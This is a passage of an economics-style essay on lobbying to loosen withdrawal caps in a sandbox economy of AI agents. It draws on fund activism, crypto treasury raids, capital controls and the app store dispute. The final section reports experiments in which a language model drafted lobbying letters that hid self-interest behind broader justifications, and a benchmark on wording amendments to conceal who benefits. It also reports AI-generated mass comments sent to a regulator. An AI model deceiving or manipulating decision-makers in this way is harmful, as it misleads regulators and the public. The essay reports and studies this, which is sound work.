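### When a bigger sandbox costs more to lobby

The fixed price of $150,000 is a simplification. A larger operator probably has more staff to persuade and more outsiders watching it, so a campaign might cost $150,000 plus 0.1% of V. When V is $100 million, the campaign would cost $250,000, slightly more than the $240,000 that one large deployer would gain. The V above which a campaign is profitable rises from $62.5 million to about $107 million for one large deployer acting alone, from $31.25 million to about $39 million for two firms, and from $12.5 million to about $14 million for all five.

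The small deployers fare much worse under this assumption. Each would lose 0.0003% of V, which is always less than a cost that rises by 0.1% of V, so none would act alone even if V were $50 billion. Whatever the size of V, a defence at the same price would need at least 334 of them acting together.

If the variable part of the cost exceeded 0.24% of V, no large deployer would campaign alone, however large V became. But if the whole cost were proportional to V, at 0.15%, a firm with 12% of V would gain more than it spent at every size, so growth would make no difference.

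### When outside harm grows faster than V

Growth may also make the operator harder to persuade. In Grossman and Helpman's formula, the operator loosens the cap if *a*, the weight it gives to everyone's welfare, is below 1.2. That threshold doesn't change with size as long as the harm to outsiders stays at 1% of V, because the harm and the five firms' gain then grow in proportion.

Now suppose that the harm grows with the square of V. It is $1 million a year at $100 million, so it is $4 million at $200 million. The five firms gain $2.4 million at that size, and the operator loosens the cap only if

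2.4 − *a* × 4 > 0,

which means if *a* is below 0.6. At $400 million the threshold is 0.3, and at $1 billion it is 0.12. Lobbying is easier to organize in the larger sandbox, but the operator is more likely to refuse.

It is a guess that outsiders' losses grow with the square of the value inside the sandbox, though there are reasons to expect something like it. The number of possible pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of their number: 1,000 agents can form about 500,000 pairs, and 2,000 can form about two million. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the collective intelligence of coordinated agents may increase with both their number and how densely they interact, if there is enough computing power. They argue for this without measuring it, and their claim is about capability, so extending it to financial harm is an inference. The claim also applies better when the sandbox grows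 because new agents join than when the same agents hold more money. The square could not hold indefinitely, because at $10 billion outsiders would lose $10 billion a year, as much as the whole sandbox contains.

The harm could also grow more slowly than the value inside the sandbox, for example if a larger sandbox attracted more outside buyers who could absorb a sudden sale. The operator would then become easier to persuade as the sandbox grew.

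If harm does grow with the square of V over some range, the operator is most exposed to lobbying when the sandbox is of middling size. Suppose an operator has an *a* of 0.3, and the five firms must spend $150,000 on the campaign and also compensate the operator for the harm it cares about. Their gain rises in proportion to V, while the compensation rises with its square. The campaign is worthwhile when the sandbox holds between about $13 million and $387 million, and most profitable at $200 million, where the firms clear $1.05 million a year. Above $387 million, compensating the operator costs too much. If the operator's *a* were 0.1, the campaign would stay worthwhile until the sandbox held almost $1.2 billion.

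Growth can also weaken the cap without any lobbying. In the earlier rumour example, outside buyers would take $6 million a month at close to full price. The 2% cap prevents a race to sell only while it keeps withdrawals below that amount, and with $300 million inside, it already allows $6 million. Unless outside demand grows too, an operator with $1 billion inside would have to cut the cap to 0.6% to keep the same protection. The large deployers would then only need to persuade the operator to keep the cap at 2%.

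### Two predictions about a partial opening

Suppose deployers request a 10% cap and the operator raises the cap only to 4%. This might strengthen their next demand, because they can now leave faster (escalation). Or it might quiet them, because part of their demand has been met and some of them have left (relief).

The case for escalation starts from Clark and colleagues' finding that a government gives way only to people whom it needs and who can credibly leave. They suggest this is one reason the US government rescued the banks faster than the carmakers in 2008. A looser cap makes leaving more credible. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traced the idea to the eighteenth century, when Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad unseen. Montesquieu thought that rulers who could no longer seize this wealth would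 have to govern more wisely. Hirschman thought that capital flight had since become a way for the rich to resist taxes and social reform. In a sandbox, the ability to leave could stop an operator from overcharging, but it could also stop the operator from restoring a cap that small deployers need. If the cap stood at 10% and the operator gave three months' notice of a return to 2%, up to 30% of V could leave before the change.

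A concession also gives deployers information about the operator. Gehlbach considers why East Germans began to protest in 1989 just as leaving became easier, even though easier exit should discourage organizing in his model. One explanation is that the public had not known how tough the government was, and took its failure to stop the departures as a sign of weakness. Deployers who had thought the cap was fixed might similarly learn from a rise to 4% that the operator will bargain.

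The argument that exit relieves pressure rests on Hirschman's 1970 book, which held that people who can leave have less reason to complain. In the 1978 article he applied this to the mass emigration from Europe before the First World War. Many of the emigrants were actual or potential anarchists and socialists, and a study of Italy found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Over the same period, many of these countries gave more people the vote. Hirschman suggested that reform may have become safer because some of the discontented had left, but he did not test this connection.

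Something similar could happen among the large deployers if they value liquidity differently. Suppose two of the five would each gain $480,000 a year from a 10% cap and the other three only $80,000 each, for the same total of $1.2 million. Either of the first two would pay for a campaign alone. If both leave after a partial loosening, the remaining three can cover the cost only if at least two of them share it.

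The next table shows both effects in the model sandbox. It uses the earlier assumption that half of the large deployers' gain comes from the rise to 4%, a quarter from the rise to 6%, and the rest from the last two steps. The dollar gains and fees are for a V of $100 million and an operator that charges 1% of balances a year.

| Cap now | Yearly gain to one large deployer from going on to 10% | V at which one would campaign alone for it | Fees lost in the first year if all five leave |
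| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $240,000 | $62.5 million | $72,000 |
| 4% | $120,000 | $125 million | $144,000 |
| 6% | $60,000 | $250 million | $216,000 |
| 8% | $20,000 | $750 million | $288,000 |

After each concession, the large deployers have less to ask for but can make a stronger threat. After the rise to 4%, none of the five would campaign alone when V is $100 million, which supports the relief prediction. But if all balances grow by a quarter, raising V to $125 million, one of them would again break even by campaigning alone.

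A stronger threat to leave also helps a large deployer press other demands. If a rival sandbox charged half the fee, the deployer would save $60,000 a year on its full balance. In the first year, it could save only about $7,200 of that under a 2% withdrawal cap, but about $28,800 under an 8% cap. The deployer may therefore escalate by asking for lower fees or lighter checks, without mentioning withdrawals again.

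### What an observer would see

If a concession escalates the pressure, the same large firms soon return to ask for more, or for something new, and they mention rivals. The operator gives way with less argument than before, and the firms that complained keep most of their money inside. If the concession relieves the pressure, the firms that complained steadily withdraw their money after the cap rises, and their requests tail off.

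A drop in requests fits both predictions, since powerful deployers may not need to ask. A further rise in the cap also fits both, since an operator whose critics have left may feel safe enough to relax the rule unprompted, as Hirschman thought some European governments had done. A better test is to list the deployers who pressed for the first change and check their balances a year later. If those balances are mostly still there and the cap is still rising, escalation is the likelier explanation.

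The operator's withdrawal rule affects who leaves. Under a general cap, deployers decide for themselves whether to leave. If the operator approves withdrawals one by one, it can release its critics, as East Germany did with some of its dissidents. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, a study of East German emigration applications, found that active opposition led to both punishment and permission to leave, and that professionals were less likely to get permission. An operator that did the same would get fewer complaints while keeping the large deployers, its most capable lobbyists.

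### What decides between escalation and relief

The pressure depends heavily on how long a partial opening keeps critics' balances in the sandbox. Under a 4% monthly cap, a large deployer that withdraws the maximum for a year takes out $5.76 million and still has $6.24 million inside. It has shown that it can leave, but it still has a reason to lobby. If the cap had gone straight to 10%, the same firm would have been out in ten months. A small loosening is therefore more likely to increase the pressure, while an opening wide enough for discontented firms to leave completely is needed to relieve it.

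The operator's dependence on fees also matters. Suppose that refusing each request is worth the earlier $100,000 a year to a company that looks one year ahead. It can refuse while the cap is 2%, but at 4% it gives in because it would lose $144,000 if all five large deployers left. The threshold is a cap of about 2.8%, and it stays the same in a larger sandbox because fees and balances grow together. A foundation funded by membership dues could welcome departures, unless the departing deployers were also dues-paying members.

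A fast-growing sandbox also depends on new deposits, which the cap does not limit. Suppose deployers add $40 million at an even pace over the coming year. If the five large ones supply half of it, they can cut the company's fees by about $100,000 by depositing elsewhere. Together with the $72,000 from withdrawing, that is enough to make the company give in even under a 2% cap. If they supply only a tenth, the combined threat is worth about $92,000, and the company can refuse. Schoppa similarly argues that losing a single subscriber puts little pressure on a health insurance provider that can sign up another.

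Hirschman's account of emigration shows that departures that once relieved pressure on a state can threaten it when newcomers stop replacing those who leave. Nineteenth-century Europe could spare its emigrants because its population was growing fast. Ireland's population had long been declining because of low birth rates and emigration. When 15 in every thousand residents were leaving each year in the late 1950s, the Irish stopped calling emigration a safety valve and began to compare it to a haemorrhage. In 1958 the country adopted an economic plan to keep people at home. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, although Hirschman notes that Britain's weakening economy may have been part of the reason. East Germany, facing a similar outflow, built the Berlin Wall in 1961. An operator with shrinking inflow has the same two options, to improve its terms or to tighten the cap.

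Finally, a growing sandbox may outgrow its rivals. Hirschman argued that the threat of capital flight is much weaker in the largest countries, because owners there feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected them to try harder to influence public opinion and policy instead. He found this prediction surprisingly accurate in several respects, though it did not explain an important group of small countries. If this pattern carries over, large deployers in a dominant sandbox would threaten to leave less often and lobby more. Their campaigns would probably also be more public than the quiet client politics that Wilson's scheme predicts.

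## What happened when holders pressed for closed pools to be opened

People have often campaigned to open pools of money that they could not freely leave, at investment funds, crypto projects, national borders and app stores. These campaigns are the best available tests of the predictions about who organizes and when an operator gives in. None of these pools was a market of AI agents, though some resemble one much more closely than others.

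### How a closed-end fund holds money in

A closed-end fund sells a fixed number of shares and invests the proceeds. Unlike an ordinary mutual fund, it does not buy shares back on demand, so a holder who wants to leave must sell to another investor. The price is usually below the net asset value (NAV), which is the value of the fund's assets per share. If the assets are worth $10 a share and the shares trade at $8, the discount is 20%. The sandbox equivalent is an economy with a withdrawal cap of zero where anyone may sell their account.

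The discount gives outsiders a reason to buy in and campaign. Someone who pays $8 a share collects $10 if the board liquidates the fund or turns it into an open-ended one, which redeems shares at NAV. The fund's manager usually resists because it earns a fee on the assets and would lose income.

*Activist Arbitrage* (Bradley, Brav and colleagues, 2008; published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2010) covers every attempt to open 142 American closed-end stock funds between 1988 and 2003. On average, the discount fell from above 20% two years before a campaign to 5.6% three years after it, counting opened funds as having no discount. Discounts tend to shrink after they have been unusually wide, so the study also compared each target with funds that had similar discounts but faced no campaign. Three years after the campaign, the targets' discounts were more than eight percentage points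 lower than those of the comparison funds. Among targets that stayed closed, this advantage disappeared two years after the campaign, so lasting gains came mainly from opening the fund.

Campaigners were more likely to target funds with larger discounts, where they had more to gain. Each extra percentage point of discount was associated with a rise of 0.66 percentage points in a fund's yearly chance of facing a campaign. That figure understates the effect, because investors who expect a campaign bid up the shares and shrink the discount in advance. After correcting for this, Bradley and colleagues estimate the effect at 1.07 points, against an average yearly chance of about 13%. The correction relies on factors that should affect the discount without otherwise attracting campaigners. One of these is open to doubt, because a "lifeboat", a fund's standing promise to act if its discount persists,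 may attract campaigners by giving them a promise to enforce.

### Cheaper communication brought more campaigns

Olson's theory predicts that campaigns become more common when holders can reach one another with little effort or expense, and a change in American rules provided a rough test. From 1956, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, treated almost any communication likely to influence a shareholder vote as a formal request for votes, which it had to review first. In 1992 it let holders talk freely and announce how they would vote, as long as they were not asking for other people's votes. Holders campaigned at 3% to 4% of the funds a year in the early 1990s and at around 30% in the peak years of 1999 and 2002.

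Other things also changed in those years, including the growth of hedge funds, though that growth was smooth, with no jump around 1992. Bradley and colleagues therefore also compared funds with each other. After the reform, a fund was 7.5 percentage points more likely to face a campaign in a given year if institutions other than the campaigners owned over 15% of its shares. Funds with larger average trades, a sign of fewer and bigger holders, also drew more campaigns. Neither pattern appeared before the reform, though the change between the two periods was statistically significant for only two of the study's four measures of communication costs.

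The number of funds that opened did not change significantly after 1992. Cheaper organizing led to many more demands, but boards could still resist them. Opening took almost three years longer at funds that elected only some of their directors each year, which meant challengers needed at least two annual votes to take over the board.

In 1997 Phillip Goldstein, who ran a $40 million hedge fund, asked shareholders of the Emerging Germany Fund to recommend that the board find a way for them to trade at net asset value. He lost by 2.7 million votes to 3.6 million. By the end of the year he and another campaigner, Ron Olin, held 14% of the shares, and three other institutions held a further 34%. Early in 1998 the fund began to pay out at least 10% of its assets a year, equivalent to a withdrawal cap of a little under 1% a month. Within weeks Goldstein nominated four candidates for the board and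 proposed opening the fund completely. The board sued Goldstein and Olin, and Olin's firms bought more shares. By January 1999 the managers had proposed opening the fund themselves, and it converted that May.

A larger demand followed the partial opening, which fits the escalation prediction. But this is a single case, and Goldstein had bought in to close the whole discount, so a payout of 10% a year was unlikely to satisfy him.

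A later theoretical model, *Activist arbitrage, lifeboats, and closed-end funds*, implies that campaigns leave investors no richer on average, because the price they paid for their shares already reflected the chance of an opening. This holds only if buyers anticipate the campaign, and small deployers who put money into a sandbox because they trust its published cap probably wouldn't.

### Seven defeats for Saba

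Saba Capital, a New York hedge fund founded by Boaz Weinstein, has run the largest recent set of campaigns. In December 2024 it set out to replace the boards of seven British investment trusts (closed-end funds). It had up to £1.5 billion invested across the seven and was the largest shareholder in each, according to The Independent's *American hedge fund Saba suffers early defeat*. On Olson's reasoning, Saba was a privileged group by itself, while the other shareholders were numerous, scattered and unlikely to vote.

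Saba lost all seven votes. At Herald, the first trust to vote, Saba cast 34.75% of the votes and all its other supporters combined cast 0.15% (Caldwell, 2025, *First of seven investment trusts wins vote against US activist*). The table compares the first and last of those defeats with three votes in 2026, two of which were much closer and one of which Saba won.

| Vote on Saba's candidates | For | Against |
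| --- | --- | --- |
| Herald, January 2025 | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Edinburgh Worldwide, February 2025 | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Edinburgh Worldwide, January 2026 | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| Edinburgh Worldwide, April 2026 | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| Baillie Gifford US Growth, October 2026 | 47.2% | 52.8% |

Private investors seem to have made a real difference. Morningstar's *UK Investment Trust Industry Completes Clean Sweep Against Saba Capital* linked the turnout at Edinburgh Worldwide in February 2025 to people who held shares through online platforms. One such platform, interactive investor, had worked to make voting easier, and its own data, reported in Esmund (2025), *‘Saba 7’ AGMs prove investors will stand up and be counted*, showed small shareholders voting in large numbers. The platform has an interest in presenting the votes this way, and wealth managers and institutions also voted against Saba. But taking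 part was plainly easy. Before the October 2026 vote, Hargreaves Lansdown's *Baillie Gifford US Growth Trust* explained to the platform's customers what was at stake and which page to log in to.

The small holders also did not have to organize themselves, because the boards had the shareholder register, a budget and a strong reason to resist, and did it for them. This is consistent with Olson, who allowed that a large group can act if someone else bears the cost, but it changes the forecast for the model sandbox. An operator that wants to keep its cap can write to all 4,000 small deployers itself at almost no cost per deployer, whereas an outsider might have to spend $20 to reach each one.

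At Baillie Gifford US Growth, a £1.1 billion trust, Saba held 29.9% of the shares and a second hedge fund, Sessa, held 7.7%, according to Daily Business' *Sessa holds balance in Baillie Gifford power struggle* (2026). If both voted every share for Saba's candidates, the board needed the votes of about 60% of the remaining shares to defeat them. Holders of about 71% of those shares voted, judging by the totals in Baillie Gifford US Growth Trust's *Result of AGM*, and 99.2% of their votes followed the board's advice. In a token vote in the model sandbox, no turnout among the other holders would be enough to defeat the five large deployers if they voted together, because they hold 60% of the votes.

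Saba stopped just short of 30% because British takeover rules would have required it to bid for the whole trust if it had reached that level. Most token votes have no comparable limit on how much one firm can hold.

### How Edinburgh Worldwide fell

Edinburgh Worldwide's shareholders rejected Saba twice, but Saba won the third vote. In January 2026 turnout was higher than the year before, but the majority against Saba shrank to 53.2%. Excluding Saba's stake of roughly 30%, 92.7% of votes went against it, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Edinburgh Worldwide IT shareholders reject Saba proposals*, down from 98.4% in February 2025. Three months later, Saba's candidates won with 62.8% of the votes cast (Baxter, 2026, *Saba gains control of Edinburgh Worldwide*).

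The defeated chair, Jonathan Simpson-Dent, said repeated attacks had "ground down" private shareholders, according to MoneyWeek's *Activist investor Saba claims first victory in UK investment trust takeover attempts*. Many had sold to institutions that wanted a share of the trust's stake in the rocket company SpaceX. Simpson-Dent had reason to deflect blame from his own record, but an analyst at the broker AJ Bell also thought the gradual loss of long-term shareholders had made Saba's task easier. By the end, a few institutions including Saba held more than 40% of the shares, according to City AM's *‘Disappointing day’: Edinburgh Worldwide admits defeat to Saba Capital*.

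Hirschman would have predicted something close to this. The private holders could sell at any time, and each one who sold removed a likely vote against Saba and often passed the shares to someone less attached to the trust. A large holder that can afford to ask every year benefits, because the small holders have to defeat every attempt. In the model sandbox, a campaign costs a large deployer $150,000 a year and could gain it $240,000 a year, so the deployer could fail in the first year, win in the second and still recover its money before the end of the third.

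Saba's behaviour just before its victory fits the model less well. In April 2026 the board offered every shareholder a chance to sell at NAV before the decisive vote. Saba and two other institutions voted the offer down by 53.8% to 46.2%, according to the Association of Investment Companies' *Edinburgh Worldwide urges shareholders to “vote in record numbers”*. Herald had planned a similar offer for all its shares, but it needed a 75% majority and Saba held more than 25%. Baxter (2026) wrote in *Saba blocks Herald trust’s exit plan* that this raised questions about Saba's aims. In October 2026 Saba and Sessa also defeated a routine resolution that would have let Baillie Gifford US Growth buy back its own shares.

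One explanation is that Saba was bargaining for better terms. In May 2026 Herald agreed to buy back up to 66% of its shares, and Saba promised to sell all of its own and leave the trust alone until 2029. Another is that control of a pool can be worth more than leaving it. After Saba won control of the board of another trust, Impax Environmental Markets, the new directors appointed Saba to manage it, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Saba planned something similar at Edinburgh Worldwide, investing the money in other British trusts. The model assumes that large deployers want to withdraw their money faster, but a deployer that saw a chance to run the sandbox and collect its fees might prefer everyone else's money to stay in.

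### What Saba won without winning votes

Saba Capital got much of what it wanted despite losing the votes. By its own count, it had six successes from its seven original campaigns by May 2026, and nine across the British market by August. Several of these outcomes are easy to confirm. City AM's *Investment trust rejects hedge fund assault ending Saba saga* reported that five trusts had offered shareholders a chance to sell, and that others had settled or agreed to convert. Smithson, a £1.8 billion trust, proposed in November 2025 to become an open-ended fund with daily redemptions at NAV, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Fund Run by Terry Smith’s Firm Plans Revamp* (2025). Schroder UK Mid Cap offered to buy back all its shares in May 2026, when Saba held 19.5%. In return, Saba promised not to campaign for three years, according to Alliance News' *Saba touts "liquidity win" as Schroder UK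 Mid Cap plans tender offer* (2026).

The same thing happened in the United States. The reporter Svea Herbst-Bayliss noted that BlackRock settled with Saba in January 2025, seven months after shareholders at four of its funds voted to keep their directors. In April 2026 a fund run by Virtus offered to buy back 25% of its shares at 99% of NAV, also in exchange for a truce. An operator may therefore win every public vote and still open its pool to avoid the next one. Anyone judging an operator's independence should count settlements as well as votes.

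These agreements also affect whether a partial opening reduces pressure or increases it. Under a standstill clause, the operator grants a partial opening and the campaigner stops pressing for a few years, whatever the campaigner would otherwise have done. The clause does not bind anyone who buys in later.

### The fight over who may vote

Several American funds organized in Maryland also tried to limit Saba's votes by opting into a state law. Under that law, a shareholder who reaches 10% of the voting power loses the votes on the extra shares unless the other shareholders restore them. Saba sued, arguing that the Investment Company Act of 1940 requires every share to carry equal votes, and lower federal courts sided with it.

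On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Saba, holding that the section of the act Saba relied on gives private investors no right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the SEC. The Court did not decide whether the voting limits are legal, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Supreme Court Shuts the Door on Section 47(b)* notes. The SEC may still act against a fund that adopts such a limit, but the fund now has much less to worry about from the shareholder whose votes it takes away.

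Both sides have since sought help from lawmakers and regulators. In *A Supreme Court Win for Fund Investors*, the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, asked Congress and the SEC for lasting protection against activists. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority proposed tighter rules on conflicts of interest where a large shareholder also wants to manage the trust. It hoped to finish them by the end of 2026, according to International Adviser's *FCA consults on changes to closed‑ended investment funds*.

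### Could outsiders buy in to a capped sandbox?

Goldstein and Saba bought into closed-end funds because holders could not redeem their shares. The model sandbox does not include lobbyists who buy in for this reason. A withdrawal cap would make accounts worth less than their balances, just as closed-end shares trade below net asset value. If the operator lets deployers sell their accounts, a specialist could buy them at a discount and then campaign for a looser cap.

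Suppose accounts sell at a 10% discount under the 2% cap, and a 10% cap would shrink the discount to 2%. If the campaign succeeds, a buyer gains 8% of the balances it has bought. On $12 million that is $960,000, four times what an ordinary large deployer would gain in a year, though the buyer gets it only once. A buyer would need only $1.9 million of balances to cover the $150,000 campaign alone, while an ordinary deployer would need $7.5 million. The buyer could reach that amount by buying out 188 small deployers, who would be glad to have the cash and, having left the pool, could no longer object.

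A specialist can also spread its costs over several campaigns and apply what it learns in one to the next. Bradley and colleagues found that a handful of investors ran most of the American campaigns, and MoneyWeek cites research that found Saba had invested in more than 40 British trusts. Ten small sandboxes with similar rules could therefore attract a lobbyist that none of them would attract alone.

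Closed-end funds differ from sandboxes in relevant ways. Shareholders who sell do not drain the fund, so it cannot suffer a run, and opening it does little harm to people outside it. Shareholders also have a legal right to vote, while a company running a sandbox could refuse to hold a vote.

### Raids on crypto treasuries

Some crypto projects keep a treasury that only a vote of token holders can release. The token sometimes trades for less than its share of that treasury, which gives holders the same incentive to press for its release as a fund's discount gives shareholders. There is often no independent board to resist, and nobody has to disclose who owns the tokens.

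Rook, a crypto trading project, quickly gave in to pressure from holders of its token. In April 2023 they voted to split from the company that developed the project and to take about $25 million of its assets with them. Much of the pressure came from investors who had bought the token because it was worth less than the treasury behind it.

Aragon, which makes software for running token-governed organizations, was a richer target, with a treasury of nearly $200 million. Its Swiss association had promised to let token holders control the treasury by vote. In May 2023 it stopped the transfer, saying that a coordinated group of investors was buying tokens to strip the treasury. Arca, an American investment firm that held the token, had asked the association to spend some of the money on buying tokens back. The association kept control of the treasury, but in November 2023 it announced that it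 would dissolve and offer holders 86,343 ether, then worth about $155 million, at a fixed rate for each token. As with BlackRock and Saba, the operator blocked the vote and later conceded most of the money.

At Compound, a lending service, a raid won approval with the votes of only about 7% of the project's ten million tokens. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of the project's own tokens, worth about $24 million, into a product that the group controlled. After earlier versions had failed, the proposal passed on July 28, 2024, by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Within days Humpy agreed to cancel the transfer in return for a plan to pay part of Compound's reserves to all holders who locked up their tokens, whereas the original proposal had mainly favoured his group.

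Nouns, a project that sells one digital collectible a day and pools the proceeds, had already tried a different approach, a rule that let a dissatisfied minority split off with its share of the treasury once enough tokens had joined. In September 2023 holders of more than half the tokens used the rule and left with about $27 million. The quarrel over the treasury mostly ended when they left, which fits the prediction that a wide opening relieves pressure, but the pool shrank by more than half.

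Of the four groups of cases, this group is closest to a sandbox run by token vote, because software enforces the rules and large holders can act within days. But the raiders wanted money that belonged to all holders, while a deployer asking for a looser cap wants its own balance back. A vote to pay out a treasury to all holders is also easier to defend than a vote that harms the losing side.

### Governments that opened their borders to capital

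Until the 1980s most governments limited how much money residents could move abroad, often through exchange controls that worked much like a withdrawal cap with approvals. In *The Obsolescence of Capital Controls?* (1993), John Goodman and Louis Pauly compare Germany, Japan, France and Italy to explain why rich countries gave up these controls. Germany and Japan had mainly kept foreign money out, and they opened first, around 1980. France and Italy had kept domestic money in, and they kept their controls until the end of the decade.

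Goodman and Pauly argue that governments gave up controls because firms had become multinational and offshore markets had grown. A company with subsidiaries abroad could move money by changing the prices or timing of payments between its own branches, and it could threaten to invest elsewhere. This made controls less useful and more costly. The firms did not have to lobby much, which fits the finding by Clark and colleagues that those who can credibly threaten to leave may never need to state their demands.

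In 1983 the French government limited what tourists could spend abroad to 2,000 francs a year, while large firms could still move money through their subsidiaries. Rawi Abdelal, in *Capital Rules* (2007), found that some French Socialists came to support lifting the controls partly because they restricted the middle class but not the rich. In a sandbox, deployers with enough accounts or outside partners might get around a cap that still binds small deployers, and there would then be a fair argument for dropping it.

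Stephan Haggard and Sylvia Maxfield studied Chile, Indonesia, Mexico and South Korea in *The Political Economy of Financial Internationalization in the Developing World* (1996). They found that governments often opened their financial systems during a balance-of-payments crisis, when money was already leaving. A government that needs new foreign money has a reason to show investors that they can take it out again, even when one would expect it to restrict outflows. This supports the prediction that an operator dependent on new deposits concedes sooner, and it suggests that a sandbox may loosen its cap in the conditions the cap was meant for.

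Later work qualifies the idea that mobile firms forced the change. Jeffrey Chwieroth (2007) studied 29 emerging markets and found that countries opened further when economists trained in free-market ideas held senior posts. This is evidence that persuasion and shared beliefs mattered, which the models of exit leave out. Abdelal found that European officials, several of them French, wrote many of the international rules for open capital markets with little prompting from Wall Street.

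Large firms did not always want opening. Malaysia imposed controls in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and made foreign investors wait a year before taking out the proceeds of selling Malaysian shares. Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton (2003) estimated that firms with ties to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, gained about $5 billion in market value that month, roughly a third of it because of those ties. Thomas Pepinsky (2009) attributes the difference between Malaysia and Indonesia, which did not impose such controls, to what each government's supporters owned. Supporters with factories and land at home could accept controls in return for cheaper credit, but those whose wealth was easy to move could not. The five large deployers might split in the same way if some had built their business around lending inside the sandbox, since a tight cap keeps their borrowers there.

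A government resembles a public operator more than a company, and it can punish evasion with prison. The national cases also don't show what a campaign cost or what one firm stood to gain, because the studies mostly infer pressure from how mobile the firms were. In 2004, American companies lobbied for a low one-time tax rate on offshore profits they brought home. That case comes closer to showing both amounts, though those firms wanted to move money into the country.

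### The app store dispute

Apple long required apps for its phones to sell digital goods through its own payment system, took up to 30% of each sale and barred developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. These rules applied to every developer, but the largest organized against them. In August 2020 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, added its own payment option to the game. Apple removed the game and Epic sued. The next month, Epic joined the music service Spotify, the dating company Match Group and others to found the Coalition for App Fairness.

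Epic was large enough to act alone. An Apple manager testified that Apple had earned more than $100 million in commission from *Fortnite*. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, said in 2025 that the legal fight had cost Epic over $100 million, not counting lost sales. Past commissions alone would barely have justified that expense, but Epic also wanted to run its own app store.

Apple first made a concession to small developers. From January 2021 it halved its commission to 15% for those earning up to $1 million a year. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that about 98% of developers fell below that line and that they brought in about 5% of the App Store's revenue. The change thus satisfied most developers at little cost to Apple and made it harder for large developers to present their complaint as one that all developers shared.

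Leaving did not work as a threat against Apple. *Fortnite* stayed off the American iPhone store for almost five years and Apple did not give way, so in the terms of Clark and colleagues it was an autonomous operator. Developers turned to lawmakers and regulators who could overrule it. In August 2021 South Korea passed a law barring app stores from forcing developers to use the store's own payment system. In the United States a similar bill cleared a Senate committee by 20 votes to 2 in February 2022 but never reached a vote of the full Senate. The European Union's Digital Markets Act began to apply to Apple in March 2024, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined the company €500 million for still restricting what developers could tell customers.

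In September 2021 the American judge rejected nearly all of Epic's claims against Apple but ordered Apple to let developers point customers to other ways to pay. Apple began allowing links in January 2024 but charged a 27% commission on most purchases made through them, which left developers almost no reason to use them. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her order and banned any commission on such purchases. Spotify and Amazon's Kindle added links within days, benefiting from a lawsuit that Epic had paid for. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the finding against Apple but ruled that it could charge some commission, and sent the case back to the lower court to decide the amount. Google, which had lost a jury verdict to Epic in 2023, proposed a settlement in November 2025 that included lower fees.

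After more than five years of litigation, the large developers had won the right to send American customers elsewhere, but the price of using it was still in dispute. A sandbox operator that lost a similar fight could grant a formal right to withdraw but add a fee or a slow approval process that removed most of the value of that right. The resemblance is otherwise limited, because loosening Apple's rule took money mainly from Apple, whereas loosening a withdrawal cap shifts losses to small deployers and outsiders.

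### Which predictions hold up

The cases support the prediction about size as it applies to the gain available to a single holder. Campaigners targeted the pools that offered one holder the most, and at American funds a wider discount brought more attempts to open them. The cases are much weaker evidence about total value. The model predicts that growth brings pressure because it enlarges the largest balances, and none of these studies separates that effect from the growth of the pool itself.

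Concentrated ownership did make organizing easier, as Olson would expect, and at the American funds both the measures of who held the shares and the change in the law support this. But it did not ensure a win. A holder with a third of the votes lost repeatedly to people who, on Olson's account, should not have voted. They did because the boards took on the cost of reaching them and voting took a few minutes. At Compound nobody tried to reach voters on the same scale, and 7% of the tokens were enough to win. The assumption that small deployers will not defend themselves is therefore safest where the operator doesn't want a defence and weakest where the operator's own income depends on keeping money in.

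The campaigns were also much more public than Wilson's client politics. Saba needed votes and Epic needed a judge, so Saba published open letters and Epic went to court on the day Apple removed its game. If a company can change its cap without asking anyone, holders would probably make the request in private and leave few records. The known contests therefore probably overstate how often small holders notice such requests.

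The French and Italian experience fits the prediction that mobile firms get what they want, and Edinburgh Worldwide fits Hirschman's warning that departures weaken those who stay. But Epic's threat to leave achieved nothing, while its lawsuit achieved something. This contradicts the rule that voice, or pressing for change from within, works only when backed by a credible threat of exit. That rule assumes that the operator makes the final decision, and Apple did not. The model's simplest assumption, that large holders want the pool opened for everybody, failed at Herald and at Edinburgh Worldwide, where the largest holder voted to keep it closed until the terms suited it.

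## When AI agents do the lobbying

In the model sandbox, most of the $150,000 cost of a campaign would pay people to study the rule, draft the case for changing it and talk to whoever decides. Deployers already own agents that can do some of this work. If the agents did most of it, a campaign might cost a tenth as much. There is no case from an agent market to study, so the evidence comes from experiments and from campaigns aimed at public agencies and legislatures.

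### Drafting the letters

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a summary of a US congressional bill and a company's description of its own business, and asked whether the bill might affect the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9%, and the previous version of the model was right in 52.2%.

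The model also drafted a letter to the sponsor of each bill it had marked as relevant. Writing for a drug company, it welcomed a bill on negotiating drug prices and asked for nothing very useful to the company. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise profits and to justify them with broader reasons. The next letter asked the negotiators to take research and marketing costs into account. A year later, *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) introduced 4,500 pairs of bills and companies for testing whether models can word an amendment to hide who benefits.

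These are old results from weak models. A withdrawal cap is also a much easier subject than an act of Congress, because it is a single number and an agent that manages a balance can work out its cost.

### Twenty thousand emails

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items usually draw only a few public comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 messages of opposition through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (Los Angeles Times, *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments*, 2026). The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five (Wilkins, *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*).

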